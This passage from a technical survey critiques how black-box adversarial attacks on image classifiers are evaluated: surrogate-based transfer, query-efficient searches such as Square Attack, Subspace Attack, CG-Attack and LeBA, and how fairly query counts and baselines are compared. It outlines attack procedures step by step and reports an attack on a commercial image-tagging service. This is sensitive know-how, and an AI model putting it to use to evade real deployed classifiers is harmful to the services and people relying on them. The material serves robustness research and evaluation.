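Each trial takes one query, and nearly every pixel value stays at the edge of the allowed range. The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50×50 pixels in a 224×224 image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their area halves eight times, ending at about 3×3. The schedule scales with the budget, so a larger budget changes how the search proceeds as well as when it stops.

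Square Attack has no surrogate, but it relies on knowledge about its targets. Andriushchenko and his co-authors chose stripes and squares because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to them. They tested these choices with untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 1,000 images. The attack averaged 401 queries when each step changed scattered pixels with independent signs. Arranging the same number of pixels in a square reduced this to 153, and giving each colour channel a single sign across the square reduced it to 73. Replacing the stripes with random noise raised the average to 91 and the median from 11 to 26. On a version of VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

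Another way the same paper deals with averages that leave out failures is to recalculate them over only the images on which every attack in the comparison succeeded. Under an L2 bound of 5 on Inception-v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries per success and SimBA 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on only 7.1%. On the images where every attack succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. This method avoids assigning an arbitrary query count to failures, but it also discards the images on which the attacks differ most.

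### Trying transfer first

Suya and colleagues call their stronger baseline Hybrid-Square. For every image under attack, it uses the surrogates to build a candidate image, then runs Square Attack on those whose candidates fail to fool the target. They took the idea from an earlier paper by Suya and other co-authors, which Tashiro and colleagues cite. The components of this baseline were therefore available when ODS-RGF came out.

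| | Square Attack | ODS-RGF | Hybrid-Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | none | four | four |
| Success rate | 100% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Mean queries | 2,317 | 1,242 | 117 |

The new average is about 5% of the old one, which suggests that roughly 95% of images needed no search at all. Let t be the share of images that succeed on the first transferred candidate, and r the average number of Square Attack queries on the rest. If the candidate takes one query, then

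mean queries = 1 + (1 − t) · r

With r = 2,317, a mean of 117 gives t = 95%. This relies on the rough assumption that the remaining images need the usual average number of queries. Images that resist transfer are probably harder for Square Attack too, and if they needed twice the average, t would be 97.5%. But the search may start from the failed candidate, which could already be close to the intended class. If that halved the number of queries, t would be 90%. The paper does not specify where the search starts.

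The ranking is more certain than the exact figure. With r = 2,317, Hybrid-Square beats ODS-RGF's 1,242 when t exceeds about 46%. If the search starts from the original image, the extra step adds at most one query per image, however bad the surrogates are.

Still, 95% is a very high rate for targeted transfer. In Suya and colleagues' own targeted experiments on DenseNet-201, one of the strongest transfer attacks reached about 85%, even with a looser bound of 16/255 (about 0.063). The appendix also lists DenseNet-121, Inception-v4, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 as the surrogates for "all of our attacks", but ResNet-50 was the target in the 2020 experiment. If Hybrid-Square used these surrogates against that target, the attacker had a copy of the target model, and almost every candidate would transfer.

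The appendix also states that the surrogates and targets do not overlap, and it lists other networks as targets. If Hybrid-Square attacked one of those, its 117 queries were measured on a different target from the two older figures. The number of images may also differ, since the appendix gives 100. However, according to the table's caption, the experiment follows Tashiro and colleagues' set-up. If that includes the surrogates, the target and the bound, the comparison is sound and the appendix describes only the paper's other experiments. Running Hybrid-Square with the four surrogates from 2020 would settle the question. Until then, the 20-fold saving is best treated as provisional.

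The experiment also gives the transfer step to only one of the two attacks. ODS-RGF could send a transferred candidate first too. If 95% of candidates succeeded and ODS-RGF needed its usual 1,242 queries for the rest, it would average about 63 queries per success, although it might still fail on a few images. The table therefore supports the claim that trying transfer first saves more queries than ODS directions do, but it does not show that Square Attack makes better use of surrogates than ODS-RGF does.

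Tashiro and his co-authors combined ODS-RGF with a transfer attack in an appendix that compares it with TREMBA, another attack that uses surrogates. They tested four target models on 1,000 images, with VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet as surrogates. The combination averaged between 34 and 161 queries in untargeted attacks, depending on the target model. It averaged between 634 and 2,006 in targeted attacks, which had to make the model assign every image the same class. The targeted averages are far above 117, so transfer probably succeeded much less often in those attacks. The appendix includes neither Square Attack nor ODS-RGF without the transferred start, so it can't fill the gap in the later comparison.

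### A baseline that saw only labels

Baselines with less information can also outperform a new attack. Suya and colleagues found this when they built an attack for target models that return only the top class and its score. An untargeted attack often works on such models without modification, because the correct class remains the top class until the attack succeeds. A targeted attack is harder, because the model's output usually omits the score that the attack needs to raise.

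The only earlier attack for this kind of feedback in Suya and colleagues' survey is a version of NES. It avoids the problem by starting from an image of the intended class and moving it gradually towards the original image while keeping the intended class in the reply. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in the same way. NES uses a fixed loss threshold to decide when to move closer to the original, but this worked badly with Square Attack, so they replaced it with a threshold that halves after ten unsuccessful steps in a row.

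With a limit of 100,000 queries, the adapted attack clearly beat NES and succeeded on just over 30% of images. But SignFlip, which also keeps the intended class on top but sees only the predicted label, was ahead for most of the range. A label-only attack is always a legitimate baseline for an attack that also sees the score, because an attacker can ignore the score. The adapted attack used the score so poorly that an attacker would usually have done better to ignore it and run SignFlip.

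Access to the score should help an attack. Suya and colleagues report about 20% success within 10,000 queries for the best label-only attack, and nearly 100% for attacks with access to every score. Their preliminary attempts to build the score into label-only attacks did not work well.

Surrogates can also make up for the missing scores. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) describes PRISM, an attack that also starts from an image of the intended class and receives only the top result. PRISM takes its gradients from a surrogate ensemble, whereas the query-based method it builds on uses 100 queries per gradient by default. A matched comparison of attacks with surrogates and top-1 feedback would need to include PRISM and label-only attacks with the same surrogates.

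### Running time instead of iterations

The transfer step in Hybrid-Square takes almost no queries but does take computation. How long the attacker runs it affects how many images are left for the search. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks at the same number of iterations, often 10 for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks have no standard number, and Suya and colleagues used 40 as their reference point. They argue that equal iterations are unfair because an attacker cares about time and some methods take much longer per iteration.

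One study compared 11 transfer attacks with widely different running times, using four surrogates. All of them extend I-FGSM, which repeatedly shifts every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient. MIDI-FGSM adds momentum from earlier steps and random changes to the input. SMI-FGSM combines gradient information from different regions of the image. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, SMI-FGSM did slightly better after 100 iterations. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of five images.

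MIDI-FGSM's success rate was under 20% when it stopped at 40 iterations, but rose to nearly 80% with more. It reached that rate in less time than Admix-FGSM, a slower attack, took to complete 40 iterations. The low rate at 40 may be partly due to the step length, which the paper sets by default to the bound divided by the planned number of iterations. With 40 steps of that length, a pixel value reaches the edge of the allowed range only if every step moves it in the same direction.

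This could easily decide which attack needs fewer queries. Suppose that Hybrid-Square used MIDI-FGSM for its transfer step and that the remaining images needed 2,317 queries each. It would average about 1,855 queries with a transfer rate of 20%, which is more than ODS-RGF's 1,242, but only about 464 with a rate of 80%. These transfer rates come from a different target and a looser bound, so the averages are not predictions for the 2020 experiment, but they show why a paper should state how long the baseline's transfer step ran.

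Choosing when to stop a transfer attack is difficult because the attacker can't see the target's outputs while it runs. In the targeted experiments, the images fooled the surrogates almost immediately, long before most of them fooled the target, so an attacker who stopped as soon as the surrogates were fooled would have lost most of the benefit. Waiting for the surrogates' loss to settle is also risky. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, untargeted success peaked after about ten iterations and then fell, while the loss on the surrogates kept improving.

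Running time can also change the ranking of attacks that rely on queries. In an appendix, Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks on Inception-v3. BayesOpt fits a statistical model to all earlier replies before choosing each query, so it becomes very slow as replies accumulate. RayS uses a search that needs much less computation. BayesOpt had the higher success rate at low query counts, but RayS did far better for the same computing time. When the attacks had access to all the scores, Square Attack beat a version of BayesOpt on both query count and computing time.

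Which measure matters depends on the target. A commercial service may charge for queries or notice a long series of them, whereas someone attacking an encrypted model on their own machine may care only about time. Running time, however, also depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. Suya and colleagues kept conditions equal by running one experiment at a time on the same machine. Times from different papers would not be comparable in this way.

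### PriSM's two comparisons

*PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) introduced two attacks that use surrogates and tested them on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Despite the name, it is unrelated to the 2019 attack. One of its attacks, SGSA, is a guided version of Square Attack. It computes a saliency map, which shows where the surrogate is most sensitive to changes, and places squares in those areas more often. According to the notes to its code, SGSA also uses smaller squares in sensitive areas and returns to random placement if the map does not help.

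The other attack, TGEA, is an evolutionary search that keeps a population of altered images, scores them on the target and uses the best to generate new ones. TGEA fills the first population with adversarial examples from the surrogate, so it combines a transfer attack with a search, much as Hybrid-Square does.

According to the abstract, both attacks use 30–60% fewer queries than "uninformed baselines". The attacks have surrogate information and those baselines don't, so this is the same kind of comparison that Suya and colleagues objected to. The abstract also compares PriSM with state-of-the-art hybrid attacks, which do have surrogates, but calls the new methods only "competitive" with them. The code notes make a stronger claim, that the methods set a new state of the art in the trade-off between queries and success.

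The most informative baseline for SGSA would be Hybrid-Square with the same surrogate. In the only published test of Hybrid-Square, trying transfer first cut Square Attack's queries by 95%, although that figure is uncertain and the datasets and surrogates differ from PriSM's. If transfer alone saved even 60% in PriSM's experiments, a saliency map that saved 30–60% would not be an improvement on it. SGSA might also complement transfer by handling the images on which transfer fails, but testing this would require measuring SGSA on those images separately.

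TGEA needs a different check, because its first population may already contain images that fool the target. Counting how often this happens would separate the benefit of transfer from that of the evolutionary search. A fair baseline would run Square Attack starting from the same surrogate examples.

### What a surrogate-free baseline can measure

A baseline without surrogates works well for measuring what a surrogate adds when the two attacks differ in nothing else. Tashiro et al. ran such a test with ODS-RGF and plain RGF, which uses random directions. In targeted L2 attacks, one ResNet-34 surrogate reduced the average number of queries from 3,141 to 1,043, while the success rate stayed at 99.3%.

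Square Attack and ODS-RGF differ in search method as well as in their use of surrogates. Comparing these attacks suggests that four surrogates save 46% of queries. Square Attack and Hybrid-Square share a search method, and comparing them suggests a saving of 95%, if the set-up was the same. A surrogate-free baseline can thus make surrogates look less valuable than they are, because the new attack may use them badly. It can also make the new attack look more novel than it is, because a simpler use of the same surrogates might have done better.

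Papers can avoid both problems by including a baseline of each kind. Cheng and colleagues took similar care when they tested P-RGF with an additional, data-dependent prior. They also added that prior to both of their main baselines, so the results with and without it show what it contributes to each method.

A comparison also needs surrogate-free baselines to detect surrogates that make an attack worse. Tashiro and his co-authors attacked an adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 with SimBA, which succeeded on 89% of images and averaged 2,824 queries. SimBA-ODS with an ordinary ResNet-50 as its surrogate succeeded on only 80% and averaged 4,337. With an adversarially trained ResNet-152, it succeeded on 98% and averaged 1,066. If every attack had used the ordinary ResNet-50, the comparison would not have shown that the attacker did better without it.

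Andriushchenko and his co-authors also left surrogate-based attacks out of their comparisons because the saving in queries does not account for the computation needed to train the surrogates, which is especially high for ImageNet. An attacker who can download a suitable pretrained model avoids this training, as Tashiro and his co-authors did in their main experiments. A suitable model may not exist if the target was trained on private data.

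## Surrogates trained on the target's own data

Nearly every result so far comes from surrogates and targets trained on the same public dataset. Someone attacking a company's private classifier usually can't count on having its training data. Surrogates trained on different data still saved queries in most experiments, but not as many. In one case, a surrogate-free attack needed fewer queries per image than a surrogate-based attack that had easily beaten it on shared data.

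### What two ImageNet classifiers have in common

Two ImageNet classifiers can have quite different architectures but still be trained on the same set of about 1.28 million photographs, sorted into the same 1,000 classes. If they come from the same software library, they often also resize, crop and rescale images in the same way. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, call this the most common setting for transfer attacks and adopt it. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, reviewed 18 earlier transfer techniques and found that the surrogate and target shared both training images and labels in nearly all of them.

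Jalwana and colleagues argue that two well-trained models of the same data develop similar internal representations, even though their weights differ. They state this as a lemma but support it with intuition rather than a proof. If they are right, the gradients of surrogates trained on other data should align less well with the target's.

As a made-up example, suppose a surrogate trained on the target's data has a gradient cosine of 0.1 with the target, and one trained on other data has a cosine of 0.02. By the a²D rule, the surrogate's gradient is worth about 1,505 queries per step in the first case and about 60 in the second. None of the experiments below measured how the cosine changes with the training data, so the real drop could be much smaller or larger.

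### Four degrees of overlap

"Different training data" can mean several things, and each one assumes a different attacker.

| Case | What surrogate and target share | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | Images and labels | The name of the target's dataset, and either a copy of it or a model trained on it |
| Same distribution | Labels and the kind of image, but no individual images | The full class list, and a source of similar images |
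| Partial overlap | Some of the images or labels | Some of the classes or image sources, and a way to match the two sets of labels |
| No shared labels | At most some general visual features | Nothing about the data for an untargeted attack. For a targeted one, a class of their own that the target confuses with the intended class |

Suya and colleagues classify both of the first two cases as complete overlap in their taxonomy. The two are worth separating because an attacker can often guess a class list without being able to get the target's training images. Suya and colleagues also note that earlier work found a large drop in success when the overlap was removed, and that attacks with partial overlap do better than attacks with none.

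The effect of the data is hard to isolate because the architecture usually changes with it. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) defines eight scenarios by whether the attacker matches the target's dataset source, architecture and class balance. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) keeps class balance fixed and applies the remaining four scenarios to deepfake image detectors: both dataset and architecture match, only the dataset matches, only the architecture matches, or neither does. Most published comparisons of prior-guided attacks cover only one of these four, in which the dataset is the same but the architecture differs.

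### Subspace Attack and its small training sets

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, trained their surrogates on separate data from the start. Their attack keeps a running estimate of the target's gradient and improves it as follows:

1. Pick one of the surrogates at random.
2. Switch off a random share of its hidden units, a technique known as dropout, and compute its gradient at the current image.
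3. Add a little of that gradient to the running estimate, and separately subtract the same amount. Query the target once along each of the two resulting directions.
4. Use the difference between the two losses to correct the estimate, then move every pixel value a fixed distance according to the estimate's sign.

Dropout makes a few surrogates behave like many, since each random selection of hidden units gives a somewhat different gradient.

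For CIFAR-10, the surrogates were AlexNet and four VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 images that other researchers collected to match CIFAR-10, whose official training set has 50,000. For ImageNet, Yan and colleagues trained three ResNets from scratch on 75,000 images, about 6% as many as in the usual training set. They took 45,000 from ImageNet's validation set and 30,000 from a separate collection. (The results table calls these surrogates "Original ResNets", evidently after the architecture.) In both cases, the surrogates' training data had the same labels and the same kind of images as the target's. The attacker in these tests knows a good deal about the target's data but has none of its training images.

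Even these small sets produced useful surrogates. Compared with Bandits-TD, the surrogate-free attack it builds on, Subspace Attack reduced the average number of queries per success from 887 to 462 against Inception-v3, from 1,437 to 680 against PNAS-Net and from 1,055 to 456 against SENet. It also failed less often on all three. The reduction was much smaller in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a wide residual network, Subspace Attack averaged 4,360 queries, only 13% fewer than the 5,003 for Bandits-TD, which Yan and his co-authors had retuned to make it a stronger baseline.

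To find out how much using separate data weakened the attack, they attacked the same wide residual network with surrogates trained on three different sets. The table gives the results with up to half of the hidden units switched off. In the last column, each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries, the full budget.

| Training images for the surrogates | Shared with the target | Mean queries, successes only | Failure rate | Mean queries per attempted image |
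|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | all | 111 | 0.2% | 131 |
| 10,000 | none | 212 | 0.3% | 241 |
| 2,000 | none | 392 | 0.3% | 421 |
| No surrogates (Bandits-TD) | – | 713 | 1.2% | 824 |

Replacing the shared data with the 2,000 separate images roughly tripled the number of queries, though it remained about half that of Bandits-TD. But the surrogates also had 25 times fewer images to learn from, and the middle row suggests that this difference in size matters a great deal. From 2,000 to 10,000 images, the training set grows fivefold and still shares nothing with the target's, and the mean over successes falls by 46%. From 10,000 to 50,000, the set grows fivefold again and now consists of the target's own training images, but the mean falls by only slightly more, 48%. The size of the set could explain almost the whole pattern. But extra data usually help less and less, so some of the second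 drop may be due to the shared images.

Without dropout, the mean fell from 519 queries to 239 and then to 59. The second drop was proportionally much larger, so shared images may matter more to an attack that follows its surrogates closely. Attacks without dropout also failed often, in 9.6% of cases with the 2,000-image surrogates. Counting those failures, they used about 1,429 queries per attempted image, well above the 824 for Bandits-TD, although their mean over successes was lower.

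A cleaner test, which Yan and his co-authors did not run, would train one set of surrogates on 10,000 of the target's own training images and another on 10,000 separate images.

### CG-Attack on split datasets

To test CG-Attack, *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) split a dataset in half, so that the surrogates and the target trained on equal amounts of separate data. CG-Attack uses the surrogates to train a generator that turns random noise into perturbations suited to a given image. When attacking the target, it keeps the generator's network fixed and adjusts only the mean and spread of the noise, based on which perturbations raise the target's loss. Feng and colleagues hoped that fixing the network would preserve what the surrogates and the target have in common, and that adjusting the noise would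 correct for their differences.

The experiments tested untargeted attacks on four CIFAR-10 classifiers, using the other three architectures as surrogates for each target. In the closed-set test, the surrogates and target had the same training set. There were also two open-set tests. One divided the images of each class evenly between the surrogates and the target. The other divided the classes, so that the surrogates and target had no labels in common.

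CG-Attack's mean query count on successful attacks, averaged across the four targets, rose from 53 with shared data to 100 with separate images and 121 with separate classes. Its success rate stayed above 98% on every target. Feng and colleagues put the drop in success rate at 0.53% and conclude that differences in training data do not significantly weaken the attack. Their per-target figures give a slightly larger drop, about 0.7 percentage points with separate images and 1.3 with separate classes.

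Those few extra failures matter once each is counted as 10,000 queries, the full query budget. The table below counts them this way, using the success rates and mean query counts that Feng and colleagues report, and averages over the four targets. SignHunter uses no surrogates, so its results show whether the targets themselves became easier or harder to attack.

| Mean queries per attempted image | Same training data | Separate images, same classes | Separate classes |
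|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | 55 | 167 | 254 |
| P-RGF | 462 | 919 | 889 |
| SignHunter (no surrogates) | 419 | 194 | 204 |

With shared data, CG-Attack used about an eighth as many queries as SignHunter. With separate images it did only slightly better than SignHunter, and with separate classes it did worse. P-RGF's query count about doubled in both open-set tests, mainly because it failed more often.

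The targets also changed, because Feng and his co-authors had to retrain them on half the data, and in the last test the targets had five classes instead of ten. The new targets were easier for SignHunter, largely because it had failed on 6.7% of images against the original VGG and failed on none against the retrained ones. If they were also easier for CG-Attack, the rise from 55 to 254 understates how much it lost. But the surrogates also had half as much training data, so part of the rise may again come from the smaller training set.

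An attacker might prefer CG-Attack even with separate classes. Its successful attacks took a median of 21 queries on every target, compared with 41 to 69 for SignHunter. It fell behind because it failed on 54 of 4,000 attempts, while SignHunter failed on 22. These failures would count against it much less under a smaller budget.

Feng and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Imagga's image-tagging system, using 20 photographs and a limit of 500 queries each. An attack succeeded if it removed all three of the original top labels from the reply. CG-Attack succeeded on 17 images, with a mean of 76 queries per success. SimBA, the best of the surrogate-free attacks, succeeded on 14, with a mean of 155. P-RGF, which had surrogates, succeeded on only 9. The three-image difference between CG-Attack and SimBA could easily be chance, although CG-Attack also needed about half as many queries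 per success.

The paper counts Imagga as a case of separate classes, on the grounds that the training sets do not overlap. It also describes Imagga's training data as unknown, so readers cannot check this. The service recognises more than 3,000 kinds of everyday object, so some of its labels very probably match ImageNet's.

A target can be hard to attack even when the surrogate was trained on the same data. Song, Go and Jung (2026) ran CG-Attack against eight ImageNet classifiers with at most 100 queries per image in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*. It fooled ResNet-50 on 44% of images but five newer architectures on only 13% to 22% each.

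### Targeted attacks without the target's labels

A targeted attack on a surrogate normally raises the score of the intended class. This is impossible if the surrogate has no such class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?*, get around this by using a stand-in:

1. Send ordinary images from the surrogate's classes to the target and record the labels it returns.
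2. Find a surrogate class whose images the target often gives the intended label. If the aim is "snake", for example, the stand-in might be "lizard".
3. Build a perturbation on the surrogates that pushes the image towards the stand-in, and send the result to the target.

TMIM and FDA are two ways to carry out the third step. TMIM raises the surrogate's output score for the stand-in class, while FDA makes the surrogate's intermediate features resemble those of that class. FDA worked much better, perhaps because the surrogate's final decision boundaries have little relevance to a target model with different classes.

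For the main tests, Inkawhich and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones and gave 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to the targets. In the easier split, both sides had some kinds of dog, cat and vehicle, while in the harder one the surrogates had all the dogs and the targets had all the cats. The surrogates were a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, and the six targets had other architectures. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16/255.

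For the best pairs of classes, FDA got the target to return the intended label on 69% of images in the easier split and 45% in the harder one, without any feedback during the attack. A close match in the first two steps did not guarantee success. With "boat" as the stand-in for "large vehicle", the rate was 2% in the easier split.

Inkawhich and his co-authors then used the transferred image as the start of a query-based search with RGF, the attack that estimates gradients from random directions. They report results for eight pairs of classes, averaged over the six targets. Averaging these again over the eight pairs gives the following success rates:

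| Starting image | No queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0% | 11% | 32% |
| TMIM | 8% | 27% | 51% |
| FDA | 43% | 68% | 82% |

For five of the eight pairs, the transferred FDA image had a higher success rate before the search began than RGF alone reached after 1,000 queries. For the other three, RGF alone needed between 500 and 1,000 queries to match the FDA image's initial success rate. The paper does not give the average number of queries per success, so we can't calculate the total number of queries saved.

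The start also helped on images where it did not fool the target by itself. RGF solved about 43% of the remaining 57% or so within 500 queries, compared with 11% when it started from the original images. Failed candidates were evidently much better starting points than the originals in the experiment by Inkawhich and colleagues. This is relevant to the Hybrid-Square experiment, where it was unclear whether Square Attack started from the failed candidates, although RGF is a different search and the eight pairs were among the more promising ones.

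The first step of the method also requires queries, which the table leaves out. Inkawhich and his co-authors treat them as "offline" because the attacker needs to send them only once and they contain no altered images. The attacker needs only the predicted label from each query, and may even be able to guess the pairs, since most are intuitive.

A larger experiment compared shared and unshared labels directly. The surrogates were ImageNet classifiers and the targets recognised 365 kinds of place, with about ten labels in common. Inkawhich and colleagues ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through one of the targets to find promising pairs of classes, and chose 20. In eight pairs, both classes were for the same thing, such as "carousel", and in the other twelve they were only related, such as "campsite" and "mountain tent". FDA succeeded on an average of 44% of images for the shared classes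 and 26% for the related ones. The surrogates, targets and attack were the same throughout, but the classes may have differed in difficulty, and success rates varied widely within each group.

Untargeted success depended much less on the labels. Across all 20 pairs, FDA made the targets misclassify at least 75% of images on average, whether or not the class was shared.

### Is it the images, the labels or something else?

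Jalwana and his co-authors compared surrogates trained on the target's data with surrogates trained on separate data, using transfer alone. They collected about two million images by searching Flickr, Google and similar services for ImageNet's class names, and trained surrogates on images from up to 25 classes. They then trained a network to generate perturbations that fooled the surrogates, and tested the perturbations on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They repeated the experiment with ImageNet-trained surrogates of the same architectures.

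| Surrogates | Accuracy lost by target, separate data | Accuracy lost by target, shared data |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 54 points | 58 points |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57 points | 68 points |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58 points | 72 points |

Jalwana and colleagues conclude that access to the target's data leads researchers to overestimate how well attacks transfer. The effect has the same direction for all three sets of surrogates, but its size is uncertain because the number of classes also differed. The ImageNet surrogates had 1,000 classes, while the figures for separate data come from the separate-data surrogates with the most classes, about 25. With the first set of three architectures, increasing the number of classes from two to about 25 raised the loss of accuracy from 34 to 54 points. Surrogates trained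 on 1,000 classes of separate images might have closed much of the remaining gap.

The data may not have been entirely separate either. Many of ImageNet's pictures also came from Flickr, and the paper describes removing irrelevant images but mentions no search for duplicates.

The importance of shared data can also depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attacks, AA and CW-EOT, across many pairs of surrogate and target. AA's success depended most on whether the two models had exactly the same underlying network, while CW-EOT's was more closely associated with shared pretraining and training data. These are correlations across existing models, which may differ in other ways, but they suggest that an effect of overlap measured with one attack may not hold for another.

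The images used to build a perturbation seem to matter less than those used to train the surrogate. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) built a single perturbation for use on any image and tested it on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Averaged over eight classification datasets, perturbations built on ImageNet photographs succeeded 69% of the time, and those built on another collection, MSCOCO, succeeded 65% of the time. The choice of surrogates made more difference. The paper calls the photographs used to build the perturbation the "surrogate dataset", but they were not used to train the surrogates, so the result does not show that training data are unimportant.

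### The case for assuming shared data

Real attackers sometimes have the target's data, or something close to it. Many companies start from public weights and train them further on their own images, and an attacker can download the same weights. Other companies use public datasets directly. The link between CW-EOT's success and shared pretraining suggests that a common starting point can help the attacker, though not always enough. Feng and colleagues mention an earlier attack that assumed the target was fine-tuned from a public model, and they describe its success rate as very low.

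The assumption is also cautious, because someone testing their own classifier can't know what data an attacker will find, and poorly matched surrogates could make the classifier look safer than it is. In the deepfake experiments, AA succeeded on an average of 7% of images when it used a single surrogate. When an image counted as a success if any of the available surrogates produced a version that fooled the target, the median success rate across targets was 97%. An attacker who can query the target could try these versions one after another.

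*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends testing a model before release with more than two surrogates, including at least one very similar to it and at least one dissimilar. It measures similarity by comparing the models' internal activations, so the tester does not have to guess it from the architecture or the training set.

Training surrogates on the target's own data helps a cautious tester find the strongest attack that anyone might manage against a classifier. But a ranking of attacks based only on such surrogates may be wrong for an attacker without that data, as the CG-Attack results suggest. To be useful for both testing and ranking, a paper would have to run every attack at two or more levels of overlap between the surrogate's and target's training data, keep the surrogates' training sets the same size, and include a surrogate-free attack on the same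 targets.

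## Queries spent before the counted attack

An attacker without the target's training data can still make a surrogate resemble the target by training it on the target's outputs, but collecting those outputs requires queries. Papers count these queries in their results when the attacker trains the surrogate during the attack, but usually omit them when the training happens beforehand. The reported count is then lower than the total number of queries used.

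Preparation queries are those the attacker sends to the target before the counted attack. For example, the results for LeBA (Learnable Black-Box Attack) include one run that counts the learning queries and one that leaves them out.

### How LeBA learns from the target's replies

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, built LeBA on a simpler attack with a fixed surrogate, SimBA++, which alternates between transfer and search:

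1. Run a transfer attack on the surrogate for ten iterations, starting from the current image, and send the result to the target. Keep it if it brings the image closer to misclassification.
2. Pick a pixel value at random, favouring those where the surrogate's gradient is large, and blur the change over the neighbouring pixels.
3. Add this change to the image and query the target. If that doesn't help, subtract it instead and query again.
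4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, returning to step 1 every twentieth round.

LeBA does the same but also records each query from step 3. The record shows how a small, known change Δ moved the target's probability for the correct class from p to p′. Once LeBA has 24 records, it adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the average of

(g · Δ − γ · (log p′ − log p))²

Here g is the gradient of the surrogate's log-probability for the correct class, so g · Δ is the change the surrogate predicts. The factor γ corrects for the difference in length between the two models' gradients. A second, lightly weighted term pushes the surrogate's probability for the correct class towards the target's. LeBA then clears the records and continues the attack.

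The learning takes no extra queries, since SimBA++ would have sent the same kind of query anyway. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, the learning reduced the mean number of queries per successful attack from 296 to 244. The first term alone reduced it to 258, and the second alone to 277.

### What the LeBA results include

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues attacked the 1,000 ImageNet images from the P-RGF paper while the surrogate was learning. The mean of 244 queries therefore includes the learning queries on every image where the attack succeeded, but not on the few where it failed. Because the surrogate starts as an ordinary ResNet-152 and improves over the 1,000 images, someone attacking only ten should expect a mean closer to SimBA++'s 296.

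Even after learning from 1,000 images, LeBA did not always need fewer queries than a good surrogate-free attack. Against VGG-16, it averaged 146 queries per success, compared with 142 for Square Attack.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues froze the trained surrogate and used it on 1,000 new images. Against Inception-v3, LeBA averaged 151 queries per success, down from 244. The drop occurred because the new images were easier, since the average for SimBA++, which learns nothing, also fell by 38%, from 296 to 183. The benefit of training is the 17% difference between SimBA++'s 183 queries and LeBA's 151 on the same images.

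The figure of 151 excludes the queries LeBA sent while learning on the first set. The supplement gives the mean number of queries per image, counting each failure as 10,000. For Inception-v3, the mean was 302.3, so training on 1,000 images took about 302,300 queries. For VGG-16, it took about 155,400.

The paper reports that the trained surrogate needed fewer queries than SimBA++ on the first set too. An attacker would rarely care about this result, because the training run had already fooled the target on nearly all of those images.

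### Amortized cost and break-even

To charge an attack for its preparation, spread the preparation queries over the images attacked. If the attacker sends P preparation queries and then attacks N images, the amortized cost is

(P + sum of attack queries) / N

or P/N plus the mean number of attack queries per image. Preparation has paid for itself when this equals the mean of a baseline that needed none. Solving for N gives the break-even point:

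N* = P / (baseline mean − new mean)

If the new attack's mean is no lower than the baseline's, there is no break-even point and the attacker never recovers the cost.

The table applies this to the frozen surrogate and the second set of images. Every mean counts each failure as 10,000 queries, and the last column is rounded.

| Target | SimBA++, mean queries | Trained LeBA, mean queries | Training queries | Break-even, images |
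|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 212.5 | 171.0 | 302,300 | 7,300 |
| Inception-v4 | 362.2 | 323.5 | 472,900 | 12,200 |
| ResNet-50 | 110.4 | 97.2 | 188,500 | 14,300 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 558.0 | 523.8 | 836,700 | 24,500 |
| VGG-16 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 155,400 | 64,800 |

The experiment attacked 1,000 new images, far fewer than needed to reach any of these break-even points. With the training queries included, LeBA averaged 473 queries per image against Inception-v3, more than twice as many as SimBA++. The break-even point for VGG-16 is little more than a guess, because LeBA saved only 2.4 queries per image, and three repeated runs of SimBA++ against VGG-16 on the first set of images differed from one another by more than that.

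This calculation assumes that the attacker had no use for the first 1,000 images. But LeBA attacked them while it was learning, and nearly all the attacks succeeded. If the attacker wanted those images too, the queries spent on them were not just preparation, and the fair comparison covers all 2,000 images. Over that full set, LeBA averaged 237 queries per image against Inception-v3, and SimBA++ averaged 293. Against VGG-16, the averages were 126 for LeBA and 137 for SimBA++. The learning queries are therefore a large overhead only for an attacker who cares about the second set alone.

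In the 2022 re-run, Lord and colleagues also trained LeBA beforehand, and their medians leave out the queries spent on the 1,000 training images. Against VGG-16, the medians were 30 queries for SimBA++ and 8 for LeBA. Suppose that training had taken 30,000 queries, or 30 per training image. With the medians standing in for means, the break-even point would be

30,000 / (30 − 8) ≈ 1,364 images

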